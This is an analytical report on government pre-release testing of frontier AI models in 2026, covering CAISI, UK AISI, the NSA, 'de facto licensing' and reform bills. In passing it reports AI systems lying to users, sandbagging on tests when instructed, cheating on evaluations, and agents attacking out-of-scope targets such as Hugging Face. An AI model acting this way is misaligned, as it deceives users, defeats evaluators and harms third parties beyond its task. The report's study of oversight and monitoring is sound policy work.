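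On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light", and the models were released to the public the next day. The government's request had delayed general release by 13 days. This is the clearest case in which government involvement before a release changed who could use a model and when, because Mr Altman had publicly stated the company's original plan. The later approval fits his account, although he had some reason to blame the government for a delay that would annoy customers.

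It is harder to tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 any safer. OpenAI kept testing the models during the preview, and some partners may have used the time to fix their own systems. But neither OpenAI nor the government has explained publicly what officials were worried about or what had changed by 8 July. A delay could have come from a serious finding, a shortage of testers, or officials wanting more time to decide what to look for.

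### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, then launched it in September even though UK AISI had seen the model attack out-of-scope suppliers in a simulation.

The public record does not show whether American officials asked for changes to Astra. They may have found nothing that worried them, or OpenAI may have dealt with their concerns privately. A company that expects a review may also strengthen its safeguards before handing over the model. The review would then have made the release safer without producing a finding, but outsiders could not tell this from a review that made no difference.

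OpenAI cancelled the GPT-6.1 Astra update later that month because it was too good at lying to users. The update failed tests run by OpenAI's own safety staff, who, unlike government testers, did not have to negotiate for a checkpoint.

The American order might have missed this problem, because its threshold covers only cyber capabilities and a model can lie to its users without being any better at hacking. CAISI or UK AISI could have tested for dishonesty under their own agreements. The government may have influenced the decision indirectly, since OpenAI was under heavy political scrutiny after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

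### Is the voluntary scheme a licence?

In June, critics from different political camps began to call the American arrangement a licensing system. One person familiar with the Fable dispute told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, makes much the same argument and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval.

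The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together let officials influence which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It worries that a president could use that control to help his friends. He might, for example, give the Republican Party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back a company's model while a rival in which his family had invested released its own. The centre cites no case of either abuse. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

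The administration maintains that participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. Officials described the Fable controls as a response to one company's conduct. A senior White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Another official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. When the dispute ended, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, praised the government and the private sector for working together as never before.

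Other statements by officials support the critics. The official who told Axios that other models were not a threat also said that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Mr Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In July a member of Congress asked Mr Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Mr Kessler replied that companies now knew that if they did not follow the order's process, his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

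Some people suspect that the Fable order was punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Mr Sacks denied any connection. The administration's restriction of GPT-5.6 gives his denial some support, because OpenAI, which made the model, had signed a contract with the Pentagon for use of its models on classified systems. But the administration sent Anthropic a legal order and OpenAI a request. Anthropic's bad relations with the government may help to explain the difference, as may the fact that Fable was already public.

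Under the American process, unlike ordinary licensing, a developer can legally release a model without approval, as Anthropic did on 9 June. Most models fall below the level that concerns officials, and open-weight models have so far been outside the framework. The two restrictions came within a fortnight of each other, before the government had written its framework, so they may show how officials improvised rather than how they will act under settled rules.

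Having no rules can be worse for developers than needing a licence. An applicant for a licence usually knows which products need one, what tests they must pass and how to appeal a refusal. Anthropic had to negotiate the return of Fable without a published standard to meet. Congress would also have struggled to oversee the process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

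The two developers objected to the process more than to government review itself. OpenAI did not believe that this kind of government access should become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE, but said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. Anthropic went further, writing even on the night of the shutdown that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Both companies had an interest in good relations with the officials who controlled their launches, so they may have been less enthusiastic about cooperation than their public statements suggest.

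"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated the most capable closed models in June and July. Anthropic needed official agreement to bring Fable 5 back after the shutdown, OpenAI waited for official agreement before offering GPT-5.6 to the public, and the administration used the language of approval. It is less certain that this continued after August, because the framework is secret and outsiders can't tell whether a developer that launches a model after a private review needed permission. The best test would be for a developer to release a covered model over officials' objections, but developers have little reason to try that after Anthropic's experience.

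## Are the reviewers equipped and independent?

A reviewer that cannot block a release has to persuade someone who can, usually the developer or a minister. If the test looks amateurish, the developer can dismiss the result as an error. If people suspect that officials told the testers what to find, they will discount even careful work. And a sound finding that is kept secret puts no pressure on anyone who hasn't seen it. UK AISI has more money than CAISI and publishes more of its results, but its access to American models depends on the developers and, as events in September 2026 showed, on the US government.

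### Money, staff and computing power

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' November 2026 report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, describes UK AISI as the best-funded government body of its kind in the world.

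The gap between the two countries is smaller than it looks from these figures. CAISI can borrow specialists from the agencies in its TRAINS taskforce, and the NSA has its own hackers and computers. But those people have other jobs, and CAISI does not control their time.

The budget difference still matters for staffing. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing, while UK AISI's would pay for 320. These numbers are illustrations, not headcounts, and leading developers pay many of their researchers far more than $250,000.

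The cost of computing varies widely between tests. Running UK AISI's hardest network test 29 times with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $4,900, which either institute could afford. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took more than 700,000 hours of chip time. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, the same search would cost CAISI about a tenth of its annual budget.

Developers can fill part of this gap. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised computing power for government testing. This helps a reviewer with few resources, but it also makes the reviewer depend on a company whose models it tests and could let the company see which tests the reviewer runs.

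Reviewers can borrow computers more easily than skilled people. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight. A reviewer has to read every step to find out whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, so each institute has to invent much of its own method.

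The number of evaluations each institute has completed is not enough to show which is more competent, since an evaluation can be anything from an afternoon of automated questions to weeks of expert work. UK AISI has published enough about its methods for outsiders to judge some of them. CAISI's supporters include OpenAI, which called in June for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI had first-hand experience of the tests, but it probably also preferred a civilian reviewer it knew to one led by an intelligence agency.

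| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | Roughly $80 million |
| Place in government | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department, with growing White House control | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Basis in statute | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers, and vulnerable to American objections |
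| Publication since June 2026 | Assessments of Chinese open-weight models, and general guidance | Evaluations of American and Chinese models, and an account of its own testing incident |

### CAISI's year

CAISI had three leaders between April and the end of the summer. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he became director, according to a June Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. There was also a reasonable argument against appointing him, since he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, but his work there was already known when he took the job.

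Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Mr Trump's first term, took over the centre and resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Mr Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director while keeping that job. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

The Wall Street Journal's sources said that in June Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put Order 14409 into effect. The White House had already told it to take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials resented Mr Cairncross's growing influence and believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that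 the whole administration was working closely together.

CAISI still published some work. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, dated 8 July and released by NIST nine days later. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI and UK AISI also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. The centre has since issued NIST guidance, under its new name, on how developers should prepare for incidents in training and testing.

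The Associated Press overstated the halt when it reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Only the reports on American models are missing, and those are the models CAISI sees before release. The explanation that the halt would last while officials implemented the order has become less convincing, because they finished the framework in August.

White House control of CAISI increased in the autumn. On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Mr Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of the story, adds that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. In November, two former officials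 told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Information and the Associated Press were probably describing the same change.

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to the people making decisions. During the Fable 5 dispute, for example, CAISI tested the safeguards but others decided what to do with the results. Testers who work beside those officials have a better chance of explaining what a result does and does not show. Being closer to the president could also bring the centre more attention and money.

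Officials who want a particular outcome can now pressure the testers before they finish. Critics told the Associated Press that findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. The same arrangement could also produce exaggerated findings against a company the president disliked. No evidence of either has emerged, but if the Wall Street Journal's sources were right about the motive for the April resignation, it suggests that a director has little protection. An informal reporting line is also harder for Congress to examine than a formal one, because it may leave no record of who gave which instruction.

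CAISI's new name matters less. In late September Mr Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", though he defined the two terms identically for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in about sixteen months. Its core duties remained close to those FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described in June 2025.

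Some of those duties are in tension with testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tasks the centre with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. NIST (2026) said in a March presentation that the centre's focus areas included spreading American AI through the economy and helping it win acceptance abroad. An adverse report on a leading American model would make both harder. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two functions in 1974.

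UK AISI is not independent of politics either. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, which wants AI to produce economic growth, and ministers use the institute to give Britain influence over a technology developed mostly abroad. They therefore have a reason to keep the American developers friendly. The institute has nonetheless published unwelcome results about those developers' models and disclosed that its own agents had attacked outside targets. The department has promised to publish the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* regularly. Ministers could still cancel an edition, but that would be noticeable.

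### The NSA's double role

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, criticises Order 14409 for concentrating power in the director of the NSA. On this reading of the order, the director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models have crossed it. If the director sets the threshold badly, or the NSA misjudges a model, no outside expert is in a position to catch the mistake.

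Many regulators, including the FDA, both set standards and apply them. But a drug company can read the FDA's rules, ask for the reasons behind a refusal and go to court. The NSA's position is unusual because its threshold is secret and the order gives developers no appeal.

The NSA also has its own interest in the models. It defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, sometimes through software flaws it has not reported to the manufacturer, and a model that finds new flaws is useful for both jobs. During the government's early access, NSA staff could in principle find flaws they wanted to keep, while the hospitals and banks that might have repaired them waited for access. The NSA could still judge a model's ability accurately, and its experience of attacking networks is the main reason to want its opinion. But this interest is a reason to give someone else a say in how long early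 access lasts and which findings go to defenders.

Ms Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Her candidates are centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict work for private clients, so they don't depend on money from the developers. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Ms Liu bases her proposal on FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors test a cloud service before the government authorises its agencies to use it.

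The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. It does not estimate the delay in days. The delay would be small if the assessors ran their tests alongside the NSA's, but larger if they waited for the NSA to finish. In that case, a developer that wanted to keep its launch date would have to submit an earlier checkpoint.

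The proposal would protect better against honest mistakes than against political pressure. The centres are independent of the developers, but they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An organisation may hesitate to tell its main customer that a result is wrong. The government could reduce this problem by letting assessors send a written disagreement to CAISI or Congress as well as the NSA.

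### What should stay secret?

Officials have good reasons to keep the details of their tests secret. A full account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. Developers could also train their models on published questions, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the internet. A model might then score well on a hacking test without being very good at hacking. If the test covered safeguards, a developer could train the model to refuse the exact requests in the test while it still answered similar ones.

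The case for a secret threshold is weaker. A developer that knew the threshold might reduce its model's hacking ability to stay below it, but if the ability is gone, the public is safer. The danger is a model that scores badly while keeping the ability, and OpenAI has shown that Astra can do this when instructed to. Secrecy also gives less protection against the companies that take part most often, because the order lets developers ask whether a model is covered, and a developer that has asked about several models can work out roughly where the threshold lies.

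Neither argument applies to the procedural rules, such as how long officials have to decide and who can extend a review, since knowing a deadline doesn't help an attacker.

Outsiders cannot look for errors in unpublished evaluations. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating, which readers know because METR published the alternative estimates. If the NSA faced a similar choice in a classified test, the public would never learn of it, and even the developer might see only the final result.

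Secrecy also hides favouritism. If officials cleared one company's model and held up a rival's with similar abilities, customers and competitors would see only the two release dates. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Members of Congress could inspect classified results in private, but in August they were still asking why CAISI had stopped publishing even its unclassified ones.

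UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview shows that a reviewer can publish useful results while withholding dangerous details. It gave the number of attempts, the average number of steps completed and the defences that the simulated network lacked. Readers could use this information to judge how far to trust the conclusion, and it would have been of little help to a hacker. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also covers hacking ability and describes the centre's methods. CAISI had no unreleased product to protect in that case, but that reason for secrecy also ends for American models once they are released.

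A reasonable compromise would keep test questions and working attacks secret, let cleared outsiders examine the threshold, and publish procedures and summary results. Some results would still have to wait, because even a short summary of an unpatched flaw in widely used software might tell attackers where to look.

### Washington first

In September 2026 Politico reported that Mr Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure the country's own systems before its partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

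The request may explain why UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 that month. Anthropic said only that the model was available to some American organisations, and Bloomberg reported that the institute had received no explanation. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model.

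The American official said the policy applied to "every new frontier model". If so, UK AISI's access to Astra shows that the policy did not always deny the British access before release. American testers may have seen Astra first. But when a developer gives outside testers only a few days, even a short head start for one government can use up the other's time.

The two governments could have avoided the problem by testing together, as they did in 2024. A foreign tester is another place secrets can leak from, and American officials have a fair claim to learn first about threats to American networks. But asking developers to keep their models from UK AISI also deprived the US government of results from an institute with about eight times CAISI's budget. UK AISI had found the way round Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched.

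On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the policy, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, and he credited conversations at a recent summit with King Charles III. The reversal had some practical effect, since UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before OpenAI released it in November.

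Asked whether the arrangement would last, Mr Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His caution was justified, because Britain had won back its access through diplomacy, and neither the original request nor its withdrawal required a change in law. An institute that depends on such favours may also hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the White House, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

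### Can officials use review to extract concessions?

A company with a finished model earns little from it until release. An official who can hold up the launch can therefore ask for things unrelated to safety, and the company may find it cheaper to agree than to argue. *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) warned in May that an administration might begin by asking for protection against cyberweapons and end by asking a developer to explain why its model disagreed with federal policy.

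Turner Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, bases this fear on China. He says the algorithm register China began in 2022 was meant as a light requirement, but regulators gradually began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety. The comparison shows how a registration rule can become a licence, but it is a poor guide to how quickly that would happen in the United States, where companies can sue the government and newspapers can report regulators' demands.

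So far there is no proven American case of a company making an unrelated concession. Anthropic's commitments to end the Fable 5 controls all concerned security and access for testers. Officials are not known to have asked the company to drop its lawsuit against the Pentagon or to change its models' political answers. But the public learned about the commitments because Anthropic and Mr Lutnick put them in writing. Neither a company nor an official would have much reason to reveal an embarrassing concession agreed by telephone.

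In preferring voluntary testing by CAISI, Mr Loesel assumes that a developer can safely refuse. He wrote a month before the export controls on Fable 5, and since those controls, refusing any agency has carried an obvious risk. Moving the tests from the NSA to CAISI would also achieve less than he hoped if CAISI's senior staff answer to the White House.

Published criteria would make some abuses easier to detect. Ms Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A community bank that met the criteria but did not get a model could then ask why a similar bank did. Criteria do less to prevent favouritism if they are vague, or if officials can choose freely among hundreds of qualifying organisations.

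Requiring written reasons would make officials connect each request to the test results. If they asked a developer to delay a launch, they would have to name the danger, describe the evidence and state what would satisfy them. The most sensitive parts could go in a classified annex. An official could still invent a security reason for a political demand, but signing it would be risky because a court or an inspector general may later compare it with the test results.

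An appeal would have to be fast to be useful. Leading models have typically stayed in the lead for about seven weeks, so a ruling in the developer's favor after three months would come too late. The person hearing the appeal would also need a security clearance and independence from the official who made the decision. American judges already handle classified evidence in some criminal and surveillance cases, which suggests that secrecy would make appeals harder but not impossible.

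These protections apply only to decisions made through the formal process. The request that delayed GPT-5.6 and the request to keep models from UK AISI both came from officials who issued no public order. A developer that wants good relations with the White House may comply without asking for reasons, and it cannot appeal a decision that was officially its own. To cover such cases, officials would have to record every request to delay or restrict a model and send a copy to someone outside the White House. Developers would also need to believe that they could refuse an unrecorded request without suffering for it later.

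## Which reforms would give review more influence?

Reviewers are most likely to change a release if they see the version the developer intends to release, see it while there is still time to change it, and can require the developer to respond. They also need rules that limit abuse of their power, since companies will resist officials they expect to act arbitrarily. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress, California officials and developers proposed ways to meet some of these conditions.

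### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the reviewing to government-licensed private organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Ms Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the July bill's procedures.

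A developer's duties would grow with its size. Any company that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report before or when it deployed the model. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation.

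A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers, but each developer would hire its own. The verifier could see unredacted records and assessments at any time. It would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. That standard is loose, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify substantial risk under it. The summary does not mention access to the model itself, so a verifier might have to rely on the developer's own tests.

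Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law, because laws are hard to update as fast as the technology changes. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that champions the idea, adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate. But a developer that can choose among competing verifiers has a reason to pick a lenient one. Apart from licensing, the bill's main safeguard against this is a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office on the verifiers' independence.

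If a verifier found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for every order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could seek a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

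Anthropic had no such protections when it received the export-control letter about Fable 5. The bill would make its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. But an official could use export controls again by citing a different danger, such as access by foreign spies. The bill also would not stop officials from making informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. Even a provisional order could use up most of a model's lead, since 45 days is almost as long as the seven weeks a leading model typically stays ahead.

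The threshold for halting a model is high, since a catastrophic risk must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that everything in the bill "with actual teeth" depends on this threshold. Fathom, which supports the bill, also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

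The objection is right about emergency orders. The known damage from the Hugging Face attack was far below $1 billion, so to issue one, officials would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do something much worse. But the bill also sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its rules on frameworks, audits and reports. A developer that ignored its own framework could face those fines even if there were no threat of catastrophe.

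The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind on developers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised this and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. According to a Politico story summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revised bill would override only less strict state laws. It would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Mr Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

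### Other federal bills

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on the same day as the revised FRONTIER Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, have outsiders check the companies' work, and let officials stop models that posed "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stricter rules. Ms Maloy, a Utah Republican, said developers should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Her remark suggests a check before general release, although the sponsors did not mention a waiting period in their announcement. They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

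Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic's version gives a developer better protection against a repeat of the Fable order, which the company has an obvious reason to want. It could also delay a suspension by hours when agents were already attacking other companies, though judges can issue temporary orders quickly when the evidence is ready. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

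Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay the evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the result. This rule would remove the most direct incentive for bias, but an evaluator that hoped to keep the contract would still have a reason to avoid upsetting the developer.

Other proposals concern the government's own testers. The Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft by Mr Obernolte and Ms Trahan, had a section on CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft) Section-by-Section Summary*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft borrowed text from an older bill that would establish the centre in law under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed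 a SAFE AI Act that would put NIST in charge of testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

A legal basis would make it harder for a later administration to close CAISI. It would not by itself give the centre a right to see models or publish its findings, and it would not protect a director from political pressure if the Commerce Secretary could dismiss them at will. According to Fladgate, a British parliamentary committee has recommended a statutory footing for UK AISI too. Anthropic could still have withheld Mythos 5.1 from a statutory institute unless the law included a right of access.

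### California's plan

On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom gave an expert working group two months to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI laws, and called for progress on a "kill switch" for dangerous models. The group's report came out on 18 November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the report proposes emergency shutdown orders if catastrophe is imminent, independent monitors in laboratories and the authority to "cap" recursive self-improvement. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations.

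Monitors could see models during training and internal use, which California now learns about mainly through the developers' own summaries. A shutdown order could have effects far beyond the state, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. That reach also makes the plan vulnerable in court, where a developer could argue that one state was setting policy for the whole country. It is unclear how far a California order could apply to a model running on computers in Texas.

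The cap would be the hardest part to enforce, because officials would have to measure how much of a company's own research was automated. Hashim and colleagues also mention limiting the share of computing power that a company uses for research and development. That would be easier to check, though a company could still dispute which work counted as research.

Congress could override much of this plan. Anthropic's draft bill would displace some state laws, including California's, and the July FRONTIER Act would probably have blocked the monitors. The revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would leave the state more room to regulate.

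### Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

In September Mr Amodei called for outside evaluators to have permanent access to AI companies and verify the companies' safety measures. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could examine a model repeatedly during training rather than wait for a release.

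The value of these promises depends on terms that remain unclear. If a company chooses its evaluators, limits what they see and receives their reports in private, it can remove critics without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI set one such limit for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack when it chose which period they could examine. It is also unclear whether evaluators have started work at either company, or whether they would report to anyone in government.

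Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is planning a bill that would require every frontier laboratory to have independent auditors who report directly to a new federal agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. The bill would also ban recursive self-improvement until the government had set rules for it, which will probably make it harder to pass than a bill that only required auditors.

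Developers might also test one another. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses in each other's models, according to Fladgate. Rivals have skilled staff, ample computing power and a strong motive to find faults. But the agreement would cover only models already on the market. Elon Musk has suggested that competing laboratories test models before release, which would be more useful but would give each company a chance to delay its rivals. Mr Amodei has sought an exemption from competition law so that laboratories could coordinate on safety, but Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions.

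The White House accord of 29 September relies on external auditors and board committees, which the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) plan to have in place by the end of January. The companies also agreed to strengthen their internal controls. Each company will hire its own auditors, although Mr Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". The committees answer to the same boards that approve the companies' strategies.

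The auditors could still find problems that a government tester would miss, such as a company routinely ignoring its own alarms. But it is unclear whether they will see unreleased models. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that received a bad audit could release its next model anyway. The main consequence would be embarrassment, and only if the result became public.

The table applies the four tests to the main proposals. The FRONTIER Act entries are based on the July bill, and the SAFE AI Act entries are based on its sponsors' announcement.

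| Proposal | Does the reviewer see the model? | Early enough to change it? | Power to require an answer? | Limits on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Records and assessments, but perhaps not the model | Yes, at the largest developers | Fines for breaking the rules, and emergency orders | Written reasons, time limits, a hearing and court review |
| SAFE AI Act | Unclear | Probably before wide use | Civil penalties and emergency powers | The sponsors promise due process |
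| Anthropic's draft | Yes, in periodic evaluations | Depends on their timing | A judge can suspend a model | The judge decides before the suspension |
| Legal basis for CAISI | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | No | Little change |
| California's plan | Probably, through monitors | Yes | Emergency shutdown orders | Depends on the legislation |
| Promised evaluators | Probably | Yes, if access is permanent | No | Little official power to abuse, but the company may control the terms |
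| White House accord | Unclear | Possibly | No | Little official power to abuse, but the company chooses its auditor |

### Approval, waiting or continuous access

The proposals draw on three general designs, which differ mainly in what happens when nobody has yet reached a decision.

#### Approval before release

The most serious objection to an approval rule, or licensing, is that officials could block a release without finding any danger, perhaps because they are short of staff or want a favour from the company.

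Supporters can reply that the law could be limited to a few models, with published criteria, deadlines and quick appeals, and that American officials already held up two major releases in the summer of 2026 without most of those limits. This answers the worry about favours well, but it is less convincing about delay, because a deadline does not give the agency more skilled testers. If the agency has to decide before its tests are ready, it will either refuse too many models or approve some that it doesn't understand.

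Requiring approval at release would also not have covered the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. This requirement makes most sense for powerful open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once they are released.

#### A waiting period with a power to object

A waiting period lets the developer release the model when the time runs out, unless officials object and give reasons, so a shortage of staff alone could not block a release. Under this rule, officials would also have had to explain the delay in releasing GPT-5.6.

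A time limit may expire before reviewers have finished, as it did for UK AISI with Fable 5, and the public may then use a dangerous model. Reviewers could reduce this risk by starting on earlier checkpoints, and could ask a judge for more time if they found a specific problem. But they would need more money than CAISI has now, and a right to see models before the review period starts.

The July FRONTIER Act has no waiting period. A developer could publish its transparency report on the day it released the model, and officials who objected to the report would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent to stop the release.

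#### Continuous access with a power to halt

Under continuous access, evaluators work inside the company, and officials can stop a training run, internal use or a release if the evaluators find a serious danger. Unlike a check at release, this arrangement covers models the public never receives.

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions. They may also have too much to read. According to Fladgate, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. Nuclear regulation offers an answer to the first problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and limits how long each may stay at one site. It also has authority over the plant's licence, so its inspectors do not need the operator's goodwill to keep their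 jobs.

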